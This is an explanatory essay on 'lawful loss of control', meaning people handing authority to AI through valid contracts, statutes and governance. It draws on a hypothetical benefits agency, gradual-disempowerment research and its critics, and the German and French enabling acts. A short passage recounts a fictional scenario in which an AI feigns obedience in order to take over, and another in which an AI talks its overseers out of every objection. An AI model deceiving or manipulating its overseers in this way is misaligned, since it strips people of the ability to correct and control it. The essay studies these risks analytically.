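# Could humans lose control of AI through lawful reforms made by insiders?

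## What it would mean to lose control lawfully

Lawful loss of control is the lasting loss of people's effective authority over AI systems through steps that were each legally valid at the time. Governments and companies already use AI systems to sort applications, screen transactions and draft policy, and some let them make decisions that officials and managers used to make. People with the legal power to do so could hand authority to AI systems through purchase contracts, statutes and board resolutions, and find out too late that they cannot take it back. This could happen without any misbehaviour by the AI, whereas most writing on loss of control concerns an AI that deceives its operators or resists shutdown. Lawful loss of control overlaps with gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them there, without any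 AI seizing power.

A hypothetical government agency buys an AI system that reads each disability benefit claim and recommends an award or a refusal. A caseworker makes the decision, and the agency can cancel the contract with ninety days' notice. By the third year caseworkers accept nearly every recommendation, because the system is usually right and they don't have the hour it takes to disagree. A manager then changes the software so that the recommendation takes effect unless a caseworker justifies departing from it in writing. In the fifth year, with a long backlog of claims, the legislature passes a statute under which the system's output counts as the agency's decision. The agency stops hiring caseworkers. By the eighth year the people who could assess a claim from the medical file have retired or found other work.

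Now a new minister wants the old arrangement back. The legislature could repeal the statute in an afternoon, but several thousand claims would arrive the following Monday and nobody in the building could decide them.

### Who signs and who decides

Nobody in this story broke a rule, and it is hard to say when the agency lost control. The statute of year five transferred formal authority, which is the decision-making power that a law, contract or company charter assigns to a person or body. Two years earlier, the system had already gained effective authority, which is the practical ability to determine the outcome regardless of who signs. The agency could have reversed both changes until its caseworkers left.

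The standard economic treatment of this gap comes from Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, who call effective authority "real" authority. Their model has a superior, who holds the right to choose a project, and a subordinate, who studies the options and recommends one. The superior manages to inform herself with probability E, the subordinate with probability e. An informed superior picks the project she likes best, worth B to her. An uninformed one approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, which on average brings her only a fraction α of B, where α measures how far the two want the same things. Informing herself costs her g(E), so her expected payoff is

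E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

The subordinate therefore makes the real decision with probability (1 − E)·e. Suppose the subordinate understands 90% of the files. If the superior understands 80% of them, the subordinate decides 18% of cases. If she gets so busy that she understands only 10%, the subordinate decides 81%, even though no rule has changed.

The superior behaves sensibly throughout, because approving an informed proposal is better than guessing, and she loses little by it if α is close to 1. In the model, overload and urgency both shift real authority to subordinates, and the benefits agency had plenty of each. But Aghion and Tirole assume that a superior with formal authority can always overrule her subordinate, and they take as given how hard it is for her to inform herself. Lawful loss of control is roughly what happens when those two assumptions fail. In the agency, it became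 much harder for the superior to inform herself when the caseworkers left.

An AI adviser can gain effective authority without anyone granting it. Users who see a system perform well may start deferring to it, and *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) describes the result as an informal hierarchy that nobody set up. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), managers can also keep the final signature while a system that selects the options and frames the trade-offs acquires the real authority. The manager's change to the software in year three is based on a contrast in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), where staff first receive recommendations that they may question and then, with identical technology, receive the same recommendations as defaults that they must justify overriding.

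### Control, and what losing it means

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways. By that definition the new minister has not lost control, since she can switch the system off whenever she likes, but if she did, there would be no one to decide claims.

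In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They say any claim about control has to specify who has it and at what level, and they argue that people can lose control without an AI gaining it. By this definition, the minister has lost control of disability policy even though she controls the machine. Both definitions are useful, but the narrower one is too easy to satisfy for AI systems that do a job people depend on.

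Revocability is therefore important. In a delegation, the holder of an authority lets another person, body or system exercise it. The delegation is revocable if those who made it can take it back, legally and in practice, without giving up more than they would accept. Official definitions now include a similar condition. The 2025 review referred to AI systems operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control", whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that regaining control would be either extremely costly or impossible.

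Both editions separate active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss, in which people delegate important decisions to systems that are too fast, complex or opaque to oversee, or stop checking because they trust the results. Competition pushes people to delegate more than they otherwise would. The 2025 edition says that passive scenarios have received particularly little study, and the 2026 edition sets them aside in a footnote. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes passively ceding control in its definition. Most lawful loss of control would count as passive, although the term fits poorly when a parliament debates a bill and votes for it.

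The people who take these steps are insiders, meaning anyone who already holds legal power in the institution that is changing, such as ministers, legislators, directors and senior officials. They need not think of the outcome as a loss. The pseudonymous essay *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should deliberately give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that revise their values through reflection, once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. Such a handover would meet the definition above if nobody could undo it, whether or not it was a mistake.

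### What "lawful" covers

A step is lawful if the people who took it had the legal power to do so and followed the procedure then in force, even if they acted foolishly or under pressure. A court may decide years later that the statute was unconstitutional or that the agency had no power to sign the contract. The step still counts because everyone treated it as valid in the meantime, and the judgment may come after the caseworkers have left, when restoring the minister's formal authority would not replace them.

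A lawful loss of control excludes forgery, votes that their organisers know to be void, and any action by an AI system beyond its permissions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists several routes by which a system can cause serious consequences, including delegation, unauthorised operation, and influence over the people who hold the decision rights. Lawful loss of control can happen through delegation or influence, but not through unauthorised operation.

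### Hard cases at the boundaries

An AI that seizes power acts without authorisation, though people may have lawfully given it the power that made the seizure possible. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Types of Handoff to AIs*, distinguishes "trust-handoff", where people give AI systems enough power that the systems could take over if they tried, from "decision-handoff", where AI systems make the decisions in practice. One of his examples comes from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of rapid AI progress. A company assigns its AI, Agent-4, to design and align its own successor, while Agent-4 also works on the company's network security and advises its leaders. In one ending, the AI has been feigning obedience and takes over. This counts as a seizure of power because it depended on concealment, even though company managers validly approved every assignment. The scenario's other ending is lawful. A human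 oversight committee keeps its legal power over an obedient AI but approves everything, because whenever members objected in the past, the AI persuaded them that they were wrong.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes an unintentional seizure of power, which is harder to recognise than a planned coup, in which a government comes to depend on highly advanced AI for critical strategic operations. If one company supplies that AI and the government can no longer refuse the company anything, voters and ministers have lost effective authority even though no one has broken the law. If the company's directors still steer the system, the wrong people control it, but this is a concentration of power and not yet a loss of human control. It becomes a lawful loss of control if the directors also come to approve whatever the system recommends and can no longer do otherwise.

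The boundary with ordinary delegation is the one that matters most in practice, since nearly all delegation to AI today sits near it. A reader of Kokotajlo's essay objected that a company's employees could ruin it if they all chose to, and that nobody describes its shareholders as having handed over trust. Much the same goes for effective authority, which subordinates hold in every large organisation. What separates the cases is whether the people at the top could still do without the delegate. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) makes this precise by treating the executed decision as a weighted average:

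decision = w × (AI recommendation) + (1 − w) × (reference recommendation),

where the reference comes from an independently validated process and w runs from 0 to 1. An agency could set w to 1 for ten years and remain in control, provided that it kept the reference process in working order.

An agency is hard to classify if it keeps a manual team whose members only review the system's output. The team is a fallback on paper, but it may not work as one. A comment on the essay *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that reviewing someone else's solution does not exercise the ability to produce one, and that reviews can sound competent long after that ability is gone. To find out whether the team can still do the work itself, someone would have to give it a batch of claims and hide the system's answers.

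### Three channels and four questions

Authority can pass to an AI system through procurement, delegation statutes or corporate governance. Procurement often requires the consent of only an official with the budget and a willing supplier. A delegation statute requires a majority of the legislature and the consent of anyone else the constitution names. In a company, the directors must consent. Aghion and Tirole note that shareholders decide only specific matters, such as a merger or a change of charter. Consent may also come well before any visible decision. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) points out that when an automated process acts, an executive may have exercised the relevant authority much earlier, by approving the process's objectives, thresholds and permissions.

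Lawyers have long dealt with a similar problem, because legislatures delegate authority to agencies that know more than they do and may drift from their original purpose. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on administrative law for rules about when delegation may occur, what it may include and which procedures constrain the delegate. Four similar questions apply to every case, historical or current: who gave the authority, under what rule, what exactly they gave, and whether they could take it back. The answers for the benefits agency are as follows.

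| Step | Who gave it? | Under what rule? | What exactly? | Could they take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Head of the agency | Procurement contract | A recommendation on each claim | Yes, at ninety days' notice |
| New default | A manager | Internal workflow rules | The outcome of every claim that no caseworker contests | Yes, by changing a setting |
| Statute | The legislature | An act of the legislature | The legal power to decide | Yes, by repeal, while caseworkers remain |
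| Staff leave | Nobody | Ordinary discretion over hiring | Nothing | Only after years of recruitment and training |

The step in the last row gives the system nothing, but it changes the final answer for every other row. An answer to the fourth question applies only to the date on which someone asks it.

### Why look at transfers between people

No one has documented a completed case of humans lawfully losing control to an AI. The closest comparisons are transfers of power between people. In Germany in 1933 and France in 1940, for example, parliaments voted to give sweeping powers to a government or its leader, and historians can trace who consented, what they believed they were granting and what happened to later attempts to undo it. Such cases can help us judge whether requiring insiders' consent protects an institution. They are weak evidence of how often that requirement fails, because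 historians have written far less about parliaments that refused such requests.

The main limit of the historical precedents is that power passed to other humans. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even the most abhorrent political and economic systems of the past needed people to run them. That reliance left people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic human needs. Human rulers depend on clerks and soldiers, who can desert, and rulers eventually die. A government that ran on AI systems might need far fewer people and would face no succession crisis.

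A person who has been given power usually wants to keep it and can send police to the chamber that is about to revoke it. The claims system in the benefits agency does nothing when the legislature repeals the statute that authorizes it, so the historical cases probably overstate how much resistance a determined legislature would meet. They probably also understate how long an arrangement could last once it no longer needs people to run it.

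## Why institutions might hand authority to AI, and why critics doubt it

The case for expecting a lawful loss of control comes down to five premises:

1. AI systems become better or cheaper than people at official and managerial decisions.
2. Competition rewards the institutions that delegate those decisions.
3. Each grant of authority is lawful and looks reasonable by itself.
4. Together, the grants take away people's practical ability to revoke them.
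5. The loss is permanent.

Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance that all five hold at about 33%. The argument needs every premise, so a critic has to refute only one, and critics disagree about which is weakest.

Most of the reasoning behind the premises comes from the January 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. It covers the economy and culture as well as the state, and includes little about particular statutes or contracts, but it explains why a government might stop needing the people it governs.

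### Why states have needed their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states currently give people roughly what they want, though nothing guarantees this. These systems do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. If AI did the work, both kinds of influence would weaken. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI would pursue those rewards more effectively. Trouble in one system also spreads to the others, as when a rich industry buys favourable regulation. On their account, people would eventually be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and might not even be able to keep themselves alive.

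The claim about human work is the most original of these. Governments depend on people in ways that strongly shape their behaviour but are easier to overlook than elections. They need taxes, which gives them a reason to keep their citizens productive. They need soldiers and police, who come from the population and may refuse to fire on it. They also need officials, who use their own judgement when they apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly in treating such needs as a main reason states became more inclusive.

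Their evidence for what happens when states need their citizens less comes from rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or other external sources. Citizens who pay no taxes take less part in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A state funded by taxes from AI companies might develop in the same way. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and remains one, so a new source of income may do less harm where institutions are already strong. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, agrees with nearly all of the paper but doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. On this view, ordinary people have influence mainly because rulers need them to work, and because they can strike or rebel.

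Kulveit and colleagues give three incentives for governments to adopt AI. A country that keeps people in charge of defence or economic planning may fall behind its rivals. AI systems could also run an administration more cheaply and consistently than a civil service. And they offer rulers more control, since a system that works as intended doesn't build a power base, take bribes or refuse orders on principle. Officials' ability to refuse orders is one of the protections citizens have now, and citizens would lose it if AI replaced those officials.

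The result could look good for a long time. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, crime and petty corruption fall and elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means. In absolute disempowerment, people lose basic freedoms, they cannot understand the rules they live under without an AI's help, and the state treats their participation as a security risk. A lawful loss of control requires only relative disempowerment, which the hypothetical benefits agency could have reached while paying every claim on time.

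### Better by whose measure?

Few critics doubt that AI will be able to do the work. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, accepts that people will eventually do almost none of the work or decision-making.

A more serious objection is that many official decisions have no agreed right answer. An agency can measure how fast a system processes disability claims, what each decision costs and how many appeals succeed, but it can't easily measure whether the system is fair to a claimant whose back pain comes and goes. Calling the system "better" may then mean only that it does better on what the agency measures. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2019 warning by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that machine learning makes us better at getting what we can measure.

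However, institutions delegate when the people running them believe a system is better or cheaper, and those people will be looking at the same measurements. A mistaken belief is enough for them to hand over authority.

Like Bentham's Bulldog, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether a handover would be bad. It argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, so refusing to hand decisions to AI systems could be a grave mistake if the systems are well aligned, meaning they reliably pursue what people want. That may be right, but the handover could still be impossible to reverse.

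### Competition, and who could call it off

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) say that competition drives what they call the erosion of control. Companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind those that let it. Once AI-managed firms set the pace of competition, other firms need more AI to keep up, and replacing human managers comes to seem inevitable, although nobody wanted to give up authority. Armies face the same choice with higher stakes, since a force without AI would lose to one that had it.

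This is a story rather than data, but the paper itself is a small piece of evidence for it. It describes the danger in detail, yet still advises governments to go part of the way, recommending AI-enabled weapons and the careful integration of AI into military command, which it calls increasingly essential.

The premise is weaker for ordinary administration. A benefits agency has no rival and cannot go bankrupt. It faces pressure from budgets and backlogs, and a finance minister can relieve both by paying for more caseworkers. Competition may also favour people for a while. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, workers will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI systems acting alone. During that period, institutions that kept capable staff and gave them good tools would win.

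*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects more generally that competitors can agree to stop. There are few leading AI companies and few states that host them, and perhaps dozens of people run them all. If alignment has been solved, superhuman AI advisers will truthfully warn those people that they are about to lose power. These leaders also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier.

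How much easier depends on how quickly they can catch a cheat. Suppose that two states choose every year whether to keep people in charge of their armed forces. Each gets 3 if both do and 1 if neither does. If only one of them delegates to AI, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each has promised to delegate for good once it catches the other doing so. A cheat then collects 5 a year for the k years before the other side notices, and 1 a year after that. If d is the weight a state puts on next year's payoff relative to this year's, restraint pays when

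3 ≥ 5 − 4dᵏ, or dᵏ ≥ 1/2.

Restraint is worthwhile only if d is at least 0.5 when cheating is detected within a year, or at least 0.84 when detection takes four years. Slow detection seems realistic, because effective authority can pass to a system without any rule changing. The calculation also assumes that cheating brings no lasting lead. If being the only one to delegate for a few years were enough to win outright, restraint would not be worthwhile at any value of d.

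thezvi points out that limiting the use of AI would mean restraining firms and individuals everywhere, which is much harder than getting a few laboratories to pause development. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also builds the best case it can for the other side. It imagines a world with about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs and hundreds of smaller firms adapting AI for particular markets. People in this world come to believe whatever justifies the way they already use AI, and many prefer systems that play down the long-term risks. The notes describe this scenario as more convincing than expected. Coordination looks plausible among a handful of heads of state deciding about nuclear command, but much less so among all insurers and hospitals.

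### Small steps that each look reasonable

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that control passes to AI through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. None of the people who make these decisions is responsible for assessing their combined effect.

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, a workshop paper set around 2049, Sahoo (2026) gives one reason institutions might keep handing authority to AI. Policy myopia is the habit of attending to visible crises before hidden structural risks. In a crisis, human deliberation looks slow and expensive, so an institution hands more decisions to AI. Its experts spend their time on emergencies or leave, which makes deliberation even slower in the next crisis.

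Sahoo also describes a "legitimacy paradox". A decision by a system with a known objective seems more legitimate than the same decision by an official with her own opinions. But this impression is strongest in fields too complex for anyone to check the results, so the system is "maximally trusted precisely when trust is most dangerous". In the benefits agency, a claimant who loses might suspect that a caseworker disliked him but see a score as impartial. If nobody can recognise the system's errors, none will be recorded.

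Sahoo gives no evidence for the paradox, and surveys find the public divided over AI's effects on jobs, trust and government, which suggests that people don't blindly trust what they can't check. The paradox may describe officials better than citizens. Sahoo's related point about appeals seems more robust. A formal channel for complaints can help an institution justify further delegation, because people see that complaints are logged and reviewed but may not notice that AI systems do the reviewing or that hardly any complaints succeed.

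The legal scholar Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that AI's operations are "legal first, a-legal later". On this account, companies deploy AI lawfully, or at least through loopholes, and governments build it into their basic functions. In time, the law can no longer classify its operations as legal or illegal, because an algorithm is not a legal person and doesn't respond to sanctions. One of Veitch's examples is a 2021 statement by the chief technology officer of Palantir, a data-analysis company, that it aimed to become "the US government's central operating system".

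The first half of the sequence fits the premise well, but the second half goes too far, at least for delegated authority. A court cannot punish an algorithm, but it can order the agency or company running it to stop, and a legislature can repeal the statute that authorises it. The minister's obstacle at the benefits agency was a lack of caseworkers.

### Would people let it happen?

The most developed criticism of the gradual story is *Why do we need social singularity?* by Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences. Jedlička accuses Kulveit and colleagues, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who gives a similar account, of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts. In their scenarios, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and people hardly resist as they lose their work and their say in government.

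Jedlička thinks this is implausible because people react to what they believe is coming, just as a rumour of insolvency can start a run on a sound bank. They also organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 for limits on the use of AI. Many of the people AI now displaces are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers were. Responses will also differ between countries, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. Fear of advanced AI might then change the course of its development before it arrives, a break Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

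The charge is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider attempts to push back and argue that these can backfire. If a government taxes AI companies to support everyone who has lost a wage, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. They also discuss revolt, and expect AI surveillance and automated police to make it much harder. But they don't explain when resistance would succeed, and Jedlička is right about that gap. Automated police forces would take years to build, and until then a strike or a lost election could still stop a programme of delegation.

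Jedlička's evidence supports both sides, though. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and lists lock-in, meaning dependence that has become too hard to end, among the mechanisms that will shape AI. Lock-in makes reversal harder. Jedlička also predicts a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose jobs and businesses depend on the technology and who would defend it politically. Its members would presumably vote against any repeal, and Kulveit and colleagues don't include such a group in their account. Jedlička also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest breaks out.

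The timing of the backlash matters a good deal, because a legislature can easily reverse course only while the caseworkers are still employed. Lawful delegation may be especially unlikely to provoke early anger, because it often consists of changes such as a new default in office software, which are harder to identify as a threat than the machines the weavers broke.

Variation between countries is more encouraging, because a government that had dismissed its experts might borrow some from a neighbour that had kept them. But it does not protect any single country from losing control. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that countries which hold back on AI will grow poorer and weaker than those which don't. That pressure could lead the neighbour to dismiss its experts too.

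### What taking it back would require

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a society that runs on AI with one that runs on electricity. In their view, turning off the AI systems that manage markets and supply chains would in time cause immense harm, as turning off the power grid would now, especially once people had lost the skills to replace those systems.

But people still control the grid even though they depend on it. Governments regulate it and can replace the companies that run it. Chin and colleagues argue more generally that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. The minister in the benefits agency could buy a rival system, instruct it in her own disability policy and switch over one weekend. She would need a few dozen people, rather than several thousand caseworkers, who could write down what she wants, decide a sample of claims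 themselves and tell which system came closer.

This objection seems to justify changing the premise. Delegation prevents an institution from taking authority back only if the institution also loses the much smaller group of people who can judge a replacement. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that institutions will lose these people, and that reviews of AI decisions will come to depend on AI.

Sahoo has tried to model the loss. Let C be an institution's capacity to contest and change what AI systems recommend, D the share of decisions it has delegated, and U a term equal to 1 in years when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Then

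C(next year) = C(this year) × (1 − δD − αU).

Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, based on studies of outsourcing and of skills that fade without practice. So an institution that delegates everything and never uses its own judgement loses 17% of its capacity a year, and half of it in under four years. In the simulations, capacity falls below the point of no return after about 18 years. Public registers for contesting decisions and similar procedural safeguards delay this to about 25 years, while protected budgets for long-term institutions delay it to about 38.

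These figures deserve little weight. The published equation has no term for growth, so capacity can only fall or stand still. Under it, even an institution that took back every decision and trained its staff daily would never recover any of what it had lost. The equation assumes irreversibility, so it cannot be evidence for it. Sahoo also argues that a rational institution would not pay to rebuild expertise, because doing so would compete for funds with urgent crises and with AI systems that already work. Yet governments pay for expensive capacities that they hope not to use, such as peacetime armies.

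*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises another objection, that ordinary citizens may well lose influence but it is hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies would. These leaders would have aligned AI, wealth and formal power. The economist Tyler Cowen similarly objects that people will own the AI systems and so control them. thezvi replies that owners will choose to let their systems act alone, because those who insist on approving everything will lose to those who don't.

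Rulers can keep formal power after losing real power. British ministers govern in the King's name, and he decides almost none of what they do. But this comparison helps the critics more than it first appears to. English kings lost their power to rivals who wanted it and had armies, not by carelessly signing it away. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. Whether power could slip away from an alert and well-advised ruler to systems that don't want it is an open question, and the history of monarchy gives no clear reason to think it could.

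### How long is permanent?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) gives the strictest account of permanence, separating two easily confused quantities. H, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how much meaningful influence people have at a given time. Q is the probability that people avoid losing this influence permanently, given some process such as widespread delegation. An occupied country may have an H close to 0 but a high Q because its allies are winning the war.

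On this account, people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and no realistic means of restoring it will ever return. Delegation, dependence and even a long interruption of control are not enough. Failure to recover by a certain date does not by itself prove that the loss is permanent, and a low estimate of Q is only a forecast.

It is hard to imagine what could show in advance that a use of AI meets this standard. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that a gradual problem gives people time to study it, so they could respond with better knowledge than anyone has today and with help from powerful AI. They would also all have a reason to act if everyone were losing everything.

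Kulveit and colleagues answer that the process may damage the means of correcting it, since voting, protest and public debate lose force as the state needs people less. Sahoo adds that AI systems may keep applying the values people wrote into them in 2026 long after those people's grandchildren have come to disagree. That is a fair answer to anyone who would hand over power because they think today's systems have good values. But both replies describe obstacles to recovery, which can last for decades without being permanent.

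As written, the premise of permanence is the least supported of the five. A lawful loss of control does not depend on it, because a loss that lasts a generation is serious enough. Estimates for the more extreme outcomes vary widely. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, put the chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result at 50%, on top of other risks. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that a world in which alignment succeeds and all humans still lose power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The two estimates concern different events, and both are personal judgements.

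### Drift, slanted advice and factions

The premises don't specify who, if anyone, wants AI to be given more authority next. Three variants of the story differ on this point, and each would produce different evidence.

In the first, institutions drift into handing authority to AI without anyone intending it. thezvi stresses that the AI systems need not be misaligned, disobey anyone or work together. If this is right, we would expect agencies to delegate in response to costs and backlogs, at a different pace in each department. We would also expect them to drop systems that disappoint them, at least early on. If they did this less often as staff left, even where the systems performed badly, that would be good evidence for drift.

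AI advice could also push institutions toward giving AI more authority. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to consult AI on what to legislate and how to word it, and an AI adviser might favour such changes without seeking power. If its developers trained it to improve measured performance, it would recommend automation wherever automation improved the measurements. An adviser that hid its aims in order to gain power would be attempting a seizure, which is a different problem. If advice is slanted, unrelated institutions that use the same system should receive similar proposals, and the system should recommend delegation more often than competent people would after reading the same files without it.

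In the last variant, a human faction gains from the reform. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. A statute might lawfully provide some of the same advantages by replacing independent officials with software the president controls. If a government's AI systems serve the institution and its rules, ministers may end up approving whatever the rules produce, which is drift again. If the systems serve one person, that person gains enormous power, and courts, legislators and civil servants have strong reasons to oppose the reform.

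| Variant | Who wants the next grant? | Where would grants come first? | What would an attempt at repeal meet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Nobody in particular | Where costs and backlogs are worst | Little opposition and a high bill |
| Slanted advice | Officials who trust the adviser | Where institutions share an adviser | Well-argued advice against it |
| Faction | The group that gains | Police, courts, budgets and elections | Organised resistance |

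*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers it much more likely that a few people will gain most of the power than that everyone will lose it, and most of the objections to the premises also suggest this. People at the top can notice what is happening, but they have a strong interest in stopping it only where it threatens them. If a faction took power, humans would have lost control only if the faction's members could no longer overrule their AI systems either.

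The variants also differ in historical precedent. Drift towards AI and slanted advice from it have none, but factions have often persuaded lawful institutions to surrender their powers. The sociologist Ivan Ermakoff has a theory of why the members of those institutions agree.

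## Germany 1933 and France 1940: parliaments that voted away their powers

An enabling act is a statute by which a legislature gives another body the power to make law. The German Reichstag passed one for Adolf Hitler's government in March 1933, and the French parliament passed one for Marshal Philippe Pétain in July 1940. In *Ruling Oneself Out*, Ermakoff (2008) calls such votes collective abdications, in which a group gives up its own power and legitimises the transfer. Many of the members who voted yes had spent their careers defending parliamentary government, and most of them knew what kind of leader they were empowering.

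### Berlin, March 1933

Hitler had been chancellor for four weeks when fire destroyed the Reichstag's chamber on 27 February. An emergency decree the next day severely restricted basic rights, and the police, helped by Nazi paramilitaries, pursued political opponents. Hitler's coalition won a majority in the election of 5 March and asked the Reichstag for an enabling act, although it could have governed under the existing constitution, as the Social Democrat leader Otto Wels told the chamber.

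The five-article act let the cabinet make laws for four years without the Reichstag, the chamber of the federal states or the president's signature, and these laws could depart from the constitution. Schneider (1953), in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, notes that the Reichstag surrendered a power that the constitution reserved for it alone. The act had precedents. Morsey (2010), in *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933*, a collection of documents, counts 136 emergency decrees and six enabling acts between 1919 and 1923, and says that they had accustomed Germans to government without the Reichstag. Part of the 1933 act's title came from an enabling act of December 1923.

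Because the Enabling Act changed the constitution, two-thirds of the deputies had to attend and two-thirds of those present had to vote for it. The government shut out all 81 Communist deputies. The governing parties also changed the Reichstag's rules so that absent members could count as present, which ruled out a boycott. Of the 120 Social Democrats, 94 came and the rest were under arrest or abroad. All 94 voted no, everyone else voted yes, and the act passed by 444 to 94.

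Keeping opponents out did not decide the result, because the act would still have had 444 of 645 votes, or 69%, if the 81 Communists and the 26 missing Social Democrats had all voted no. The Deutscher Bundestag fact sheet *Das „Ermächtigungsgesetz“ vom 23. März 1933* makes the same point about the Communists but adds that it remains disputed whether the act met the constitution's requirements. The state treated the act as valid for twelve years, so it narrowly counts as a lawful step under the definition above.

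The deciding votes came from the Catholic Centre Party, with 72 deputies, and its ally, the Bavarian People's Party, with 19. The Centre could not have blocked the act alone, but if both parties had voted no, the act would have had 353 of 538 votes, six too few to pass.

Hitler won the Centre over with promises. According to the fact sheet, he and his interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, offered to preserve the Reichstag, the federal states and the rights of the churches, to let a Reichstag committee review new laws, and to seek a treaty with the Vatican. The Centre wanted a letter, and according to the memoirs of Heinrich Brüning, a Centre deputy and former chancellor, Hitler agreed to sign one limiting his use of the act. When it had not come by the second reading, Ludwig Kaas, the priest who chaired the party, went to ask, and Hitler told him that he had signed it and sent it to Frick. Kaas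 asked again as the voting began, and Frick assured him that a messenger was on the way. The Centre voted for the act, and the letter never arrived. Brüning's memoirs appeared only in 1970 and differ in places from his earlier accounts, so the details may be wrong, but Morsey confirms that the party was expecting a letter.

### Vichy, July 1940

Germany invaded France on 10 May 1940 and overran much of it in six weeks. Pétain, an 84-year-old hero of the First World War, became head of government and signed an armistice on 22 June. His deputy, Pierre Laval, told members of parliament that he wanted an authoritarian regime aligned with Germany and Italy. Neither the defeat nor the armistice required such a regime. Lacroix, Méon and Oosterlinck (2023), in *Political Dynasties in Defense of Democracy*, point out that France could have appointed a caretaker government, as Belgium and the Netherlands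 did.

On 10 July the two chambers met in the casino at Vichy, where the government had retreated, and passed a one-paragraph act. It gave the government full powers to issue a new constitution under Pétain's authority and signature. The nation was supposed to ratify this constitution, but the act set no deadline and no date on which the powers would lapse.

Of the 847 members, 669 took part: 569 voted for the act, 80 voted against it and 20 abstained. The absentees could not have changed the result. They included prisoners of war and members who had sailed for North Africa on the liner *Massilia*. Chemins de mémoire's *10 July 1940* notes that the Communists had already lost their seats after the German–Soviet pact. Jules Jeanneney, the president of the Senate, was among those who abstained, according to Henning's *La résistance légale des présidents de chambre*. Four years earlier he had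 called the Senate the attentive guardian of the republic's institutions.

Members had little time to organise. Fewer than 300 had reached Vichy by 8 July, the parties had collapsed, and nobody saw a draft of the act until the 9th. But newspapers were already describing it as a revolution, and Laval had been open about his aims, so only members who arrived late could have misunderstood what the act would do.

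### Could they take it back?

Neither parliament took back its powers itself. The German act was due to lapse in 1937, but the Reichstag, by then under Nazi control, renewed it that year and again in 1939. Hitler extended it by decree in 1943, and the Allies repealed it in September 1945. In France, the day after the vote, Pétain adjourned both chambers until he chose to recall them. He never put a constitution to the nation. Charles de Gaulle's provisional government declared the act void in August 1944, while Allied armies were retaking the country.

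The four-year limit may have made the German act easier to vote for, but it gave no protection, because an expiry date works only if the legislature is still free to refuse to renew the law when that date comes.

### Fear, error and conviction

In Politika's *Abdication and political collapse*, an essay mainly about the German vote, Ermakoff tests three common explanations for such decisions.

Fear is the most obvious explanation for the votes, though Ermakoff argues against it. Nazi activists outside the opera house where the Reichstag was meeting demanded full powers and threatened trouble. At Vichy, military police surrounded the casino, Laval spoke of labour camps, and a later president of the Assemblée nationale described the pressure from Laval's followers as almost physical. Ermakoff's main counterevidence is that all 94 Social Democrats voted no, even though they were in more danger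 than the Centre's deputies and some of them thought that abstaining might win them tolerable terms.

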